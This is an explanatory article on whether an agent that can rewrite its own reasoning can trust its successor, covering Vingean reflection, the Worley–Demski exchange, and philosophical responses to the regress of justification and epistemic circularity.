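# Self-trust in agents that can rewrite their own reasoning, and whether knowledge needs justified foundations

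## What does it mean for an agent to trust its own reasoning?

Self-trust, in epistemology and in the theory of rational agents, is an agent's reliance on its own later beliefs or choices. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs and goals, which includes people and some computer programs. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have asked since antiquity whether a belief can be knowledge if it ultimately rests on something that nobody has justified. More recently, logicians and decision theorists have asked whether an agent that can rewrite its own reasoning can have good grounds for approving the reasoner it would become.

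Suppose that a program plans deliveries for a warehouse. Part of it is inference code, which takes in facts about orders and roads and draws conclusions from them, and one of the actions open to the program is to overwrite that code with something else. A candidate replacement turns up. It runs faster and appears to reach conclusions that the present code misses. Should the program install it? It could try the candidate on last month's orders, but the present code would have to interpret the results. It could look for a mathematical proof that the candidate never errs, and then the present code would be doing the proving. Any flaw in the present code may therefore turn up again in the verdict, and the machine contains no second, neutral reasoner to appeal to. (A human engineer who steps in to check is in much the same position with respect to her own brain, except that she cannot swap it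 for another.)

Much of the standard theory of rational choice leaves out agents that can change their own reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what that theory lacks, illustrates the gap with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and never has to think about his own mind, because his mind is not part of the game. Emmy acts in the real world and is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, so she can improve herself, but then she has to worry about whether her changes really help and whether they preserve her goals. Alexei is a fixed reasoner, meaning that he cannot alter his reasoning procedure. Emmy is a self-modifying agent. Her successor is the agent she becomes after changing herself, or one she builds to act for her. One self-modifying agent might rewrite itself only when it has a proof that the rewrite is good, while another might act on fallible grounds for thinking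 the rewrite is probably good.

### Three senses of self-trust

People use "self-trust" for at least three things in this field, and an agent can have one of them without the others.

In one sense, an agent trusts its successor when it has proved that whatever the successor concludes will be true. The reference entry on self-copying agents at LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, uses this sense for agents that reason by pure logic from shared axioms. The delivery program would have to prove, before installing the candidate, that the candidate will never draw a false conclusion from true data. This is a severe demand, because the proof fails if even one error is possible.

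Expecting later beliefs to be accurate is a much weaker form of trust than assuming they will be right. A forecaster who on Monday gives a 60 per cent chance of rain on Saturday can expect her Friday forecast to be better, since she will have seen four more days of weather, but she need not suppose it will be right. *Vingean reflection*, from Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, describes the same attitude in a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. If the player expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, it would stop and move. It keeps thinking because it expects the extra thoughts to help, though it cannot know beforehand what they will be.

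Trust may also mean that the agent has no wish to change what it will later choose. (When the agent is a program, "wish" and "want" are shorthand for its decision rule ranking one option above another.) Arbital calls an agent reflectively stable if it already thinks the way it wants to think. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time. Keeping them is usually called tiling, after the identical tiles that repeat across a floor.

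Being willing to leave a choice to one's future self is different from expecting that self to have accurate beliefs. A man who is giving up smoking may be sure that tomorrow evening he will know exactly where his cigarettes are and what they do to his lungs, but still throw them away tonight to stop himself from choosing to smoke. Most people, on the other hand, are content to decide tomorrow what to have for lunch without first having proved anything about their future selves.

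### Belief, proof and probability

A belief is whatever a reasoner takes to be true. *The Regress Problem*, a scholarly chapter on justification, opens with a list of things people believe, including that the earth is a spheroid and that Stockholm is the capital of Finland. The second is false, because the capital is Helsinki, but it is still a belief. Knowledge has to be true, but a true belief isn't always knowledge. A card player who feels certain that the next card is a queen, and is right, has made a lucky guess. On the traditional account, the guess lacks justification, which is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, as opposed to what merely causes it. A nightmare can cause a traveller to believe that tomorrow's flight will crash, but it doesn't justify the belief the way an inspector's report of a cracked wing would.

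Someone may then ask what justifies relying on the inspector, what justifies that reason, and so on. This is the regress of justification, the argument that if every belief needs a justified reason, the reasons must run in a circle, go on forever, or stop at something unjustified. A foundation is a belief or rule that supports others but has no support itself.

In logic, a formal system is a language together with mechanical rules for deriving some of its sentences from others. An axiom is a sentence that the system starts from without deriving it. A proof is a list of sentences in which each is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier sentences in the list. For example, a system could have one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, which permits the step from "n is even" to "n + 2 is even". In that system, "0 is even; 2 is even; 4 is even" is a proof that 4 is even.

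The toy system is sound, meaning everything it proves is true. If we add "7 is even" as a second axiom, the system also proves that 9 and 11 are even, so it is no longer sound. It is still consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, because it cannot prove that any number is *not* even. It would prove both a sentence and its denial only if we added a further axiom, such as "9 is not even". Consistency is therefore weaker than soundness. This matters to an agent that relies on proof, because if it checked only that its successor never contradicts itself, the successor could still keep proving false statements.

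The toy system contains only sentences about even numbers. Richer systems of arithmetic can encode their own sentences and proofs as numbers, so they can prove statements about what they prove. An agent needs a system of that strength to state that its successor's proofs are reliable.

Most beliefs outside mathematics have no proof. A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how sure a reasoner is, such as the forecaster's 0.6 for rain. Probabilism is the view that beliefs come in degrees that should obey the laws of probability, so a forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain must give 0.4 to no rain. Bayesians are probabilists who also have a rule for revising these numbers as evidence comes in. Probabilism fits well with fallibilism, the view that people can know or reasonably believe something even though they might be wrong.

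### Trust without prediction

If a candidate successor is more capable than the delivery program, the program can't avoid general questions about soundness or accuracy by working out what the candidate would do in each situation and approving it if it likes every answer. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, explains why with an example from chess. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play those moves and be at least as good at chess. Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to give up knowing its moves in advance to build a machine that outplayed them.

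Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that the programmers still understood the criterion by which the machine chose its moves, so they knew it would try to win. They based this on how it searched through possible continuations of the game. The stronger such a program is, the more confident an observer can be about the result and the less confident about the next move.

A reader commenting on the Arbital entry correctly objects that a person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand and predict every move. This would take an absurd amount of time, so the principle is best read as applying to predictors with limited time and no machine to help them. The delivery program is in the same position, because it would gain nothing from the faster code's speed if it had to simulate that code step by step before trusting it.

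The observation about chess becomes a requirement for agents that build or become their successors. This requirement, called the Vingean principle, is that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular choices. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the task of making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even when they are far more intelligent than the agent.

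In formal work, the principle requires the agent's argument for approving its successor to mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for every action". The agent may use the premise "whatever move the successor makes, the successor will have proved that move safe", but not "the successor will move the knight". To conclude that whatever move the successor makes will be safe, the agent must also accept that what the successor proves is true, meaning that the successor's proof system is sound. If the successor reasons just as the agent does, the agent must accept this about its own system.

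### The exchange between Worley and Demski

A discussion on LessWrong connects the old question about foundations with the newer one about successors. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2021) first asked what a sandwich is. Suppose part of the answer is that it is three inches tall, and someone has measured it with a ruler. How does she know that the ruler is accurate, or that her eyes and brain can read it? She needs a criterion to tell whether something is true, and she seems to need another to tell whether that criterion is any good. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm posed the difficulty as two questions, what we know and how we decide whether we know it, each of which appears to need an answer to the other first. Worley held that nobody can solve this problem, and that people get by because they tolerate unjustified assumptions that work well enough for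 their purposes. He advised people to "hold the problem" rather than act as though it had gone away.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents who later co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, replied in the comments under Worley's post. He did not expect a large disagreement once each of them had translated the other's terms, but he objected that "the problem of the criterion" names several problems at once. One is how to answer a sceptic who denies that anyone knows anything for certain. Demski was happy to concede this point, since a Bayesian can do without certainty. Another is the regress of justification, which he thought troubles only those who accept its premises. He also distinguished the empirical question of how people and animals come to know things from the normative question of what one ought to believe. Demski worried that someone who had dealt with one of these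 problems would think the others were settled too, or would apply an impossibility proof for one to the rest.

Worley accepted much of this but stood by the regress argument. He answered that knowledge does rest on some foundation, and that people try hard to get that foundation right by demanding justifications for it. Demski replied with four claims.

1. The premises of the regress contradict one another. They require a justification for every belief, and they rule out both circles of justification and endless chains of it. Nobody who believes anything at all can meet all of these conditions. Demski would teach the argument to beginners as a warning against naive ideas about justification, and he found it strange to go on treating it as a paradox.
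2. A machine that cannot justify its reasoning goes on running. An agent need not know how it knows in order to know: "the default outcome is that you keep running as you've run". Demski did add that such an agent still has a large problem of self-trust, because it achieves things over time only by cooperating with itself.
3. An agent that can rewrite itself might lose what it knows. For this agent, Demski wrote, knowledge that it cannot justify "actually might evaporate". The delivery program would be an example if it had a policy of keeping only those rules of inference that it could vouch for, and then found that it could vouch for none.
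4. Accepting probability in place of certainty removes most of that danger. Löb's theorem, the result in logic that stands in the way of an agent that acts only on proof and wants a successor with the same proof system, has no probabilistic counterpart on Demski's account. An agent that can put up with being fallible is therefore much better off.

Demski himself drew the parallel with scepticism. Scepticism stops being a problem once one no longer demands certainty, and he thought that giving up this demand also answers the more sophisticated regress that self-modifying agents face.

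The meaning of "self-trust" shifts somewhat in this argument. The perfect self-trust that Demski would give up is proof that the agent's later conclusions are true. An agent without that proof can still expect its later beliefs to be accurate, but this doesn't settle whether it will leave its own later choices alone. Demski and colleagues separate the two questions in their 2025 paper. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, but note that he did not go on to show that such reasoners tile, meaning that they would leave their later choices alone.

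Worley conceded that he might be assuming too readily that formal systems are the best way to an accurate picture of the world. But anyone who uses a formal system has to ground it in some assumption that has no justification of its own, and he thought the important question was how people arrive at assumptions that lead the rest of the system to beliefs that track reality. Moving to probabilities does not obviously remove that question, since a Bayesian has to start from some set of probabilities. In his original post, Worley lists the search for the right starting set as one of the disguised forms of the problem of the criterion.

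Worley based this position on a picture of knowledge from cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. A control circuit observes the world and reduces its observations to a signal. A thermostat, for instance, reduces a whole room to one number, which is a temperature rather than a humidity because the device exists to control heat. The compression loses information, so what the circuit "knows" is uncertain, and the choice of what to keep depends on the circuit's purpose. Worley thought that all knowledge is like this. Demski replied that he found the picture neither weird nor uncommon, but he did not understand how Worley could find the premises of the regress sensible and also endorse an argument that they are inconsistent.

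Worley said he would have to think about it. By then he had come to accept that one can know something without believing that the knowledge is justified, which is close to Demski's point about the machine that keeps running. But he kept his emphasis and turned it into a book, *Fundamental Uncertainty* (2026). The review *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction* accepts the book's thesis only in part. It summarises the thesis as saying that circularity makes our knowledge of the truth fundamentally uncertain, that we cope by making pragmatic assumptions that serve our goals, and that the truth we can know therefore depends on what we care about.

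## Is a belief still knowledge if its foundations are unjustified?

The regress of justification places three demands on a person's beliefs, each of which sounds reasonable alone.

1. Every belief has a reason, and that reason is also something the person believes.
2. No chain of reasons is circular, so a belief never turns up among its own reasons, however far back one looks.
3. No chain of reasons is endless, so none runs through infinitely many different beliefs.

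Demski's claim that nobody who believes anything can meet all three demands has a short proof. If each of a person's beliefs must have a reason that she also believes, then that reason needs its own reason, and the chain has no last step. If a belief appears twice in the chain, the reasons between its two appearances form a circle, which breaks the ban on circles. If no belief repeats, the chain runs through infinitely many different beliefs, which breaks the ban on endless chains. A person with finitely many beliefs cannot have an endless chain of different ones, so for her the demand for reasons and the ban on circles already conflict.

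Suppose the warehouse's delivery program holds just three beliefs: A, that the van will reach the shop by noon; B, that the ring road is clear; and C, that the traffic feed is accurate. The program believes A because of B, and B because of C, since the feed reports a clear road. If nothing supports C, the program holds a belief without a reason. It could support C with B, by noting that the feed reported a clear road and the road is clear, but then B and C each depend on the other. Supporting C with A, or with itself, also makes a circle. The program could add a fourth belief, D, that the feed agreed with the drivers' reports all last month, but then D would need a reason, which raises the same problem.

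Sextus Empiricus, who recorded the arguments of the ancient Greek sceptics, concluded from considerations like these that people should suspend judgement. Most philosophers since have instead given up one of the demands, though they disagree about which.

### Which demand to give up

Foundationalists don't require a reason for every belief. Peter Klein, in *Infinitism*, quotes an early version of this view from Aristotle, who complained of people who "seek a reason for things for which no reason can be given". Aristotle's point was that reasoning has to start from something that is not itself a product of that reasoning.

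Foundationalists don't usually regard such a starting point as unjustified, because something other than another belief may justify it. Someone with a headache is justified in believing that she has one, and she doesn't seem to infer it from anything. The regress argument shows that if reasoning gives anyone knowledge, then some knowledge doesn't come from reasoning. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that there is any knowledge at all, so the argument doesn't prove that such foundations exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* therefore adds the premise that justified belief is possible for beings like us, which only the most radical sceptics would reject.

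Foundationalists have to explain what makes a foundation reasonable. Descartes is the usual example of a philosopher who wanted foundations that could not be mistaken. "I exist" meets that standard because nobody could believe it falsely, and so does "I have at least one belief". Very few other beliefs about the world do, and nobody can derive the position of a van from those two. The standard also accepts too many mathematical beliefs as foundations. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so a person who believes one cannot be wrong, even if he barely understands it and guessed.

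Most foundationalists today accept foundations that might be false, such as beliefs about what one seems to see. Klein asks why a chain of reasons should stop at these. He imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who thinks that any belief formed on a Wednesday needs no further support. Nobody holds this view, because there is no reason to think that beliefs formed on Wednesdays are more often true than those formed on Fridays. But if a foundationalist defends her own stopping place by saying that beliefs of that kind are usually true, she has given a reason for them, so the regress continues.

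Coherentists allow circular justification. It is hard to defend a small circle in which each belief passes justification to the next. If B is already justified, it doesn't need C's support, and if it isn't, it can't justify C. Most coherentists instead hold that justification belongs to a whole web of beliefs that fit together, and that each belief is justified by being part of the web. This is more plausible, but claims can fit together without being true, as they do in a good novel. Klein, drawing on the philosopher Ernest Sosa, adds that this view has the same structure as foundationalism, because it too starts with beliefs that are justified by having a certain property, in this case belonging to a coherent web. Coherentists still have to explain why beliefs with that property are likely to be true, since a property such as having been formed on a Wednesday wouldn't justify a belief.

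One of Worley's readers objected to Demski that circular support justifies too much. Demski answered that a belief should have to fit with all the believer's other beliefs, which rules out many beliefs. The reader replied that people who start from different beliefs might then never agree. Demski did not deny this, but he doubted that any theory could guarantee agreement when information is limited.

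Klein is an infinitist, so he allows endless chains of reasons. He holds that no reason is ever beyond challenge. The old objection, also Aristotle's, is that people have finite minds and cannot work through infinitely many reasons. Infinitists agree that every chain anyone actually recites comes to a stop, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* explains. They require only that a further reason be available if somebody legitimately asks for one. They can add that a finite mind arguably has infinitely many justified beliefs already, such as that 2 is greater than 1 and that 3 is greater than 1. This seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone has an endless supply of new reasons for thinking that the ring road is clear.

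A harder objection is that if each reason only transmits justification from the one before, an endless chain might contain no justification to transmit. Klein replies that reasoning also creates justification, so giving a reason for a belief makes the belief better justified even if nobody has yet defended the reason. That would explain where justification comes from, but a foundationalist may well ask why an undefended reason needs another reason behind it if it can already improve a belief's justification.

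### The problem of the criterion

The regress starts with one belief and the question of what supports it, while the problem of the criterion concerns how anyone could begin to sort knowledge from mere belief. In the lecture *The Problem of the Criterion*, Roderick Chisholm (1982) borrows Descartes's image of a person sorting good apples from bad ones. She can do this because she already knows how a good apple looks and tastes. But she can't check her method of sorting beliefs unless she already knows which beliefs are good.

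Chisholm thought there were only three ways to respond. A methodist starts with a criterion for knowledge and uses it to work out what she knows. John Locke did this when he held that a belief is credible only if it has the right connection to sense experience. Chisholm objected that starting with such a broad rule is arbitrary, and that the rule rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. When David Hume applied it strictly, he was left with knowledge of his own sensations but not of trees or houses.

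A particularist starts with cases of knowledge and looks for criteria that fit them. G. E. Moore, for example, held up his hand, said that he knew it was a hand, and concluded that any theory which implied otherwise was wrong. A sceptic holds that nobody can answer either of Chisholm's two questions without first answering the other, so nobody can answer them at all.

Chisholm was a particularist, but he admitted that he could not argue for this without presupposing it, since "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". The best he could say for particularism was that "we do know many things, after all". Kevin McCain, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the problem, objects that this just repeats the particularist's assumption. But the sceptic also assumes that neither question has an independent answer, so a failure to prove the other two positions doesn't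 establish scepticism.

The ruler example in Worley's post best illustrates Demski's complaint that "the problem of the criterion" names several problems. If we ask how someone knows that the sandwich is three inches tall, we may be demanding certainty or starting a regress, neither of which troubled Demski. Or we might be asking about her history, namely how she came to have this belief and why creatures like her so often get such things right.

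People can investigate the history of a belief. Demski thinks circularity is even useful here, because a theory of how people learn things should explain how people could learn that theory. He gives the example of theories of the brain that require a ready-made cell for every concept. It is hard to believe that the brain already had a cell for the concept of such a theory before anyone had thought of it.

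Resolving the regress still leaves open what she ought to believe about the sandwich. A person can know that not all her beliefs need reasons and still wonder whether to trust a cheap ruler. Worley replied that he was most interested in where knowledge comes from and had little to say about what to believe.

### Knowing without being able to show it

Chisholm denied that knowing something requires showing that one knows it, and quoted Spinoza: "In order to know, there is no need to know that we know". A baker, for example, may be able to tell by touch that dough is ready and be right every morning, yet have no answer when someone asks how she knows. If knowledge required showing that one knows, she wouldn't know that the dough is ready. If Spinoza is right, someone who runs out of reasons in an argument may still know the thing they were arguing about.

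Klein agrees that a proposition can be justified for someone without the further proposition "this is justified" being justified for her. But he thinks that if somebody asks whether her starting points are likely to be true, and she understands the question but has no answer, she is less entitled to go on believing as firmly as before. The baker is a difficult case for Klein, because it would be odd if she lost her knowledge of dough when a customer asked her a question about epistemology.

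The disagreement is about what has to be inside the believer's view. Internalists hold that a person is justified only if something available to her mind counts in favour of the belief. Externalists deny this, and the best-known externalist theory is Alvin Goldman's reliabilism. The basic idea is that a justified belief is one produced by a reliable process, meaning a process that usually yields true beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, Goldman's early theory has two clauses:

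- **Beliefs that don't come from other beliefs.** If a reliable process produces a belief from something other than beliefs, such as light reaching the eye, the belief is justified.
- **Beliefs that come from other beliefs.** If the starting beliefs are justified, and the process usually turns true beliefs into true beliefs, the resulting belief is justified.

Both clauses have an exception for a person who has good reason to doubt the belief. Suppose someone looks out of the window, sees rain, and infers that the match is off. If her eyesight is reliable, her belief about the rain is justified under the first clause. Her belief about the match is then justified under the second, if rain usually stops play. She doesn't need to believe anything about her eyesight, because the regress stops at the fact that it is reliable, whether or not she could defend that fact.

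Internalists think that externalism makes justification too easy to get. Suppose a man predicts that Fred will die soon because a line on Fred's palm is short. Even if short lines happen to be correlated with short lives, his prediction seems unreasonable, because he has no reason to believe in the correlation. This case suggests that someone who infers a conclusion from evidence needs justification for thinking that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. Externalists deny that this is required.

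Laurence BonJour's case of Norman raises the same problem for beliefs that involve no inference. Norman is a highly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against his having this power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York, and he has no other evidence about where the President is. Reliabilism appears to count Norman's belief as justified, but from his own point of view it is no better than a hunch, and many philosophers find it unreasonable of him to hold it. Keith Lehrer's similar character, Truetemp, has a chip in his head that he doesn't know about. The chip gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, which he has never checked.

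Goldman replied that people in Norman's position do have grounds for doubt, so the exception would apply. Other reliabilists thought a critic could rewrite the story to remove those grounds. Jack Lyons proposed that only perception can produce foundations. He argued that if Norman belonged to an alien species that had evolved organs for clairvoyance, his belief would seem as reasonable as the beliefs we form when we look at a table. Truetemp's chip is not a perceptual organ, so on this account his belief about the temperature isn't justified. Michael Bergmann defended externalism by attacking the alternative, which requires Norman to be aware of something that supports his belief. It seems that he must then also be aware that it supports the belief, which starts another regress.

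The cases do seem to show that people want more than reliability from a justified belief. It is less clear whether they show that Norman knows nothing. Sosa distinguishes "animal knowledge", which requires only a sufficiently reliable faculty, from "reflective knowledge", which also requires some understanding of why the faculty gets things right. On this division, Norman could have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge, and a person whose reasons have run out might still have a great deal of animal knowledge.

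Truetemp's situation is close to that of an agent after someone has altered its reasoning without telling it. If the chip is accurate, an externalist can say that Truetemp knows the temperature. But that wouldn't help a man who is still deciding whether to have the chip put in, because he needs some reason to think it is accurate.

### Knowing without being certain

A fallibilist answers the sceptic differently, by arguing that someone can know something even though she might be wrong about it. Suppose a dispatcher has checked two cameras and believes that the ring road is clear. The sceptic argues that she doesn't know this, because both cameras could have frozen a minute ago. The fallibilist accepts that they could have, but says she can still know that the road is clear if it is clear and she has good grounds for thinking so. If the cameras did freeze and a lorry has overturned, she didn't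 know that it was clear.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty. Chisholm similarly advises trusting the senses unless something about the particular occasion, such as a memory of having been drugged, gives a reason to suspect them. But the regress arises even without a demand for certainty, because someone can ask for a reason for a belief held with 80 per cent confidence just as easily as for one held with complete confidence.

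Suppose two dispatchers see a report from a data feed that the road is clear. They agree that the feed reports "clear" 90 per cent of the time when the road is clear, and 20 per cent of the time when it is blocked. They differ in their prior, which is the probability each gave to a clear road before seeing the report. If the prior is *p*, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability as 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)). A dispatcher who started at 0.5 should now be at about 0.82, and one who started at 0.1 should be at about 0.33. Both have the same evidence and have done the arithmetic correctly. Either can justify her prior by citing earlier evidence, but she needed a still earlier prior to interpret that evidence. Eventually she arrives at a prior that no evidence supports, and this prior is a foundation even though it is a number rather than a firm belief.

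After five independent "clear" reports of the same quality, both dispatchers' probabilities should be above 0.99. But they converge because the dispatchers agree on how strongly a report counts as evidence, and because neither started with a probability of zero. If one thought the feed reported "clear" at random, the same five reports would not change her probability.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Why Pragmatism Cannot Save Us*, Willis tries to state the regress so broadly that giving up certainty cannot avoid it. He drops justification and asks only that people not hold "merely bald assertions", claims that no theory of good reasons would support. His main targets are pragmatists, who accept beliefs provisionally and keep the ones that work. Willis objects that they need a standard for what counts as working, and that this standard is either a bald assertion itself or needs support. The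 objection applies fairly directly to Worley's advice to tolerate unjustified assumptions that work well enough.

Willis allows externalists one way out, which is to defend externalism itself only by externalist means, for instance by holding that a reliable process led them to it. His own sceptical conclusion is that people should suspend judgement about whether anyone can establish the grounds of reasons, but that they can keep their everyday beliefs.

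### What Worley thinks is left

Worley thought the problem survives all these answers. In his original post, he argued that every attempt to solve it begs the question somewhere. He said methodism is a form of particularism that takes the criterion on trust, and even sceptics need some reason to prefer scepticism. He thought pragmatism was basically right but worried that it lets people stop looking too easily. Assumptions that work for one purpose can fail when a person comes to care about something else.

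Demski replied that people should give up demands that contradict one another. He allowed that a sceptic could assume for the sake of argument that every belief needs a reason, show that this leads nowhere, and then drop the assumption. His only objection was that it is "a bit rude" to bring the assumption in without admitting it. But someone who has dropped the assumption can't go on citing the regress as a reason to worry about foundations, and Demski suspected that Worley was doing this.

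Philosophers had already had a similar argument about the problem of the criterion. Robert Amico held that the problem dissolves once people see that nobody can answer it in a way that would satisfy the sceptic, just as nobody who understands that a circular square is impossible still wonders how to make one. Sharon Ryan objected that Amico had simply agreed with the sceptic. Andrew Cling objected that the problem would exist even if no sceptic had ever lived. On his account, people find three claims plausible that cannot all be true: beliefs can have reasons, reasons need reasons of their own, and no circle or endless series could supply them. McCain reports that, in Cling's view, pointing out this inconsistency reveals the problem but does not dissolve it.

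Cling makes a fair point, and it applies to Demski as well. The proof that the three demands conflict does not establish which one to drop, and each school's choice has a drawback. Demski still leans towards coherence, and he endorses the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's defence of examining one's reasoning using that same reasoning. Once someone has dropped a demand on grounds she is prepared to defend, the regress gives her no further reason to think she has lost her knowledge.

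Her starting assumptions may still be unreliable. If they regularly lead her to false beliefs, then on a reliabilist's account those beliefs were never justified, and becoming comfortable with fallibility will not justify them. Demski's reply does not resolve this part of Worley's worry. Whether her assumptions are reliable is a question about the world that she can investigate, but only with the same faculties and assumptions she wants to check.

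## Can a way of reasoning support itself without arguing in a vicious circle?

Yudkowsky thinks people should check their assumptions even though the faculties they use to do so rest on those assumptions. His 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, which Demski endorsed in his exchange with Worley, starts with the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. People believe this because it has risen on thousands of earlier days. This is a good reason only if the future will resemble the past, and the obvious reason to think it will is that it always has. Someone could appeal instead to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, but people trust the razor because it has worked before.

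Yudkowsky treats "Should I trust Occam's razor?" as an ordinary question, asking how well the razor has worked and whether the universe looks like one in which it would work. He asks similar questions about his own brain and gets a mixed answer. Natural selection shaped human brains for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, which is a specific reason to distrust them on some problems. But it would also have eliminated animals that were hopeless at reasoning, so it is unsurprising that brains often get things right.

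Anyone who asks these questions is already using her brain, and probably Occam's razor too. Yudkowsky accepts this because she has nothing else to ask them with. If she let a computer program answer them, she would still be the one deciding to trust the program. She also couldn't find an argument that assumes nothing about how to reason, because a listener with no way of reasoning could no more be persuaded than a rock. He concludes that she should use every means of reasoning she has.

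Yudkowsky thinks people can find flaws in their reasoning even while using it to examine itself, and the examination would be worthless if they couldn't. People who lose their religion notice while they still believe that prayers go unanswered, or that the story of creation makes little sense even on its own terms. They don't first empty their minds and judge their faith from outside. He advises anyone whose principles turn out badly to change them and then go over everything again with the improved ones. He exempts no assumption, including those that the examination relies on.

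### The reasoner who learns backwards

The rules of probability don't exclude bad starting points, as Yudkowsky shows with an urn. Nine balls have come out, three red and six white. Someone who began by thinking every proportion of red equally likely should give a probability of 4/11 that the next ball is red. Someone who began certain that the urn held ten red and ten white balls should say 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red. For the second person, each red ball makes another red one less likely. If the urn held slips of paper that decided whether the sun would rise, and she was certain that only some of them were marked "yes", her confidence in the next sunrise would fall every morning.

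Yudkowsky imagines creatures who always assume that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, and when asked why they stick to the rule, they reply that it has "never worked for us before".

This is a joke, but it is also a correct application of their rule. Suppose the rule has failed 1,000 times. By their reasoning, something that has happened 1,000 times is unlikely to happen again, so the next prediction should succeed. When it fails too, they have 1,001 failures and are more confident than ever. An ordinary reasoner looks at her record of successes and expects more of them. She and the creatures are each applying a rule to its own record, and both rules pass. (The backward rule passes only while it goes on failing. A long run of successes would give its users a reason to drop it.)

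A fuller examination seems unlikely to help these creatures. Yudkowsky would point out that natural selection quickly removes animals that reason this way. This persuades people who already learn from the past in the usual way, but the creatures could agree that such animals had always died out and infer that their own luck was about to change. So his advice helps someone who already reasons fairly well, but may do nothing for someone who reasons badly enough. Yudkowsky comes close to granting this when he raises the worry that most randomly generated minds would be wrong even after they had become self-consistent. He answers that evolution did not generate human minds at random. This is true, but the evidence for it comes from biologists who learned from the past in the usual way.

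### Does circular support justify too much?

Another of Yudkowsky's examples illustrates the reader's objection to Demski that circular support justifies too much. A sheet of paper contains two sentences, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If people could learn about helium by believing statements because they support each other, they could also learn about the rest of the world without observing it.

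Demski's stricter test, that a belief must fit with everything else the believer thinks, easily rules out the claim on the sheet of paper. If helium atoms weighed 20 grams each, a party balloon would have roughly a tenth of the mass of the moon, which anyone who has held one knows is false. Yudkowsky's own objection is that nothing about helium influenced what the writer put on the sheet, so it could be right only by coincidence.

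The backward reasoners also pass the stricter test, because their rule fits with all their other beliefs, including their beliefs about its failures. Coherence with existing beliefs rules out more than coherence alone, but how much more depends on what those beliefs are. The same reader also objected to Yudkowsky's question about what else he could possibly use. Even if people have no alternative to their present reasoning, it doesn't follow that it is any good.

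Demski admits that the essay gives readers no firm test for telling good circles from bad ones. Yudkowsky says that common sense should be enough, and he expects that people bent on misusing the distinction will defend even a scrap of paper that says "Trust me". To draw the line more sharply, Demski suggests distinguishing between using a principle and assuming it as a premise. A person who reviews her past inferences and finds that most of them turned out well uses inference to do so, but she doesn't assume "my inferences are reliable" as a premise. This separates her from someone who trusts the scrap of paper, but not from the backward reasoners, who also use their rule without assuming it as a premise.

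### Alston on epistemic circularity

William Alston had made a similar distinction in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. An argument that a source of belief is reliable is epistemically circular if the arguer has to rely on that source to accept the premises.

Suppose a researcher collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed using their senses. She checks each one, finds that 97 per cent were true, and concludes that sense perception is reliable. One of the beliefs was that there was a goldfinch outside a kitchen window. To check it, she had to look, examine a photograph, or read an instrument, all of which require her senses. "Sense perception is reliable" is not among her premises, but she acts as if it were true every time she records a success.

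Alston concluded, surprisingly, that this argument can still justify the belief that the senses are reliable. On reliabilism and many other theories, a person can be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch at the window without first being justified in believing that her senses are reliable. If so, her premises are justified and she can generalise from them in the normal way. The argument won't persuade someone who doubts his senses even in practice, since he won't accept the premises, but it may properly reassure someone who relies on his senses all day and has started to wonder whether he has any reason to.

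Alston did find that nobody can show both that they are justified in trusting their senses and that they are justified in each premise they use along the way. If the researcher tries, within a few steps she needs the premise that her senses are reliable, and her argument becomes logically circular. Alston compared this to tying things down with rope. People can tie down any particular belief as firmly as they like, but they can't also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

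But a crystal gazer can argue the same way. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston conceded that if crystal gazing is reliable, its record can be used to show that it is. Such an argument doesn't help someone find out which sources to trust. Alston fell back on the practical defence that people cannot investigate anything without some way of forming beliefs, and could hardly give up the ways they have. This is close to Yudkowsky's question about what else he could use. *Epistemic Circularity* points out that a sceptic can agree that carrying on this way is sensible and still deny that the resulting beliefs are justified.

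### The fuel gauge that confirms itself

Jonathan Vogel (2000) devised a case that makes this kind of argument look much worse. Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, goes through it in detail. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. One morning she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
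3. So the gauge is right this time.

She gets her belief about the reading from her eyes and her belief about the tank from the gauge. Since her eyes and the gauge are both reliable, a simple reliabilist has to count both beliefs as justified, and it follows from them that the gauge was right this time. The next day the gauge reads "half", and she records another success. After ten days she has ten successes out of ten and infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. She never looked in the tank, so it seems absurd to say she has learned anything about the gauge.

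Titelbaum points out that if Roxanne already knew the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could reach her conclusion from a single reading. So the fault is not that she generalises from ten cases.

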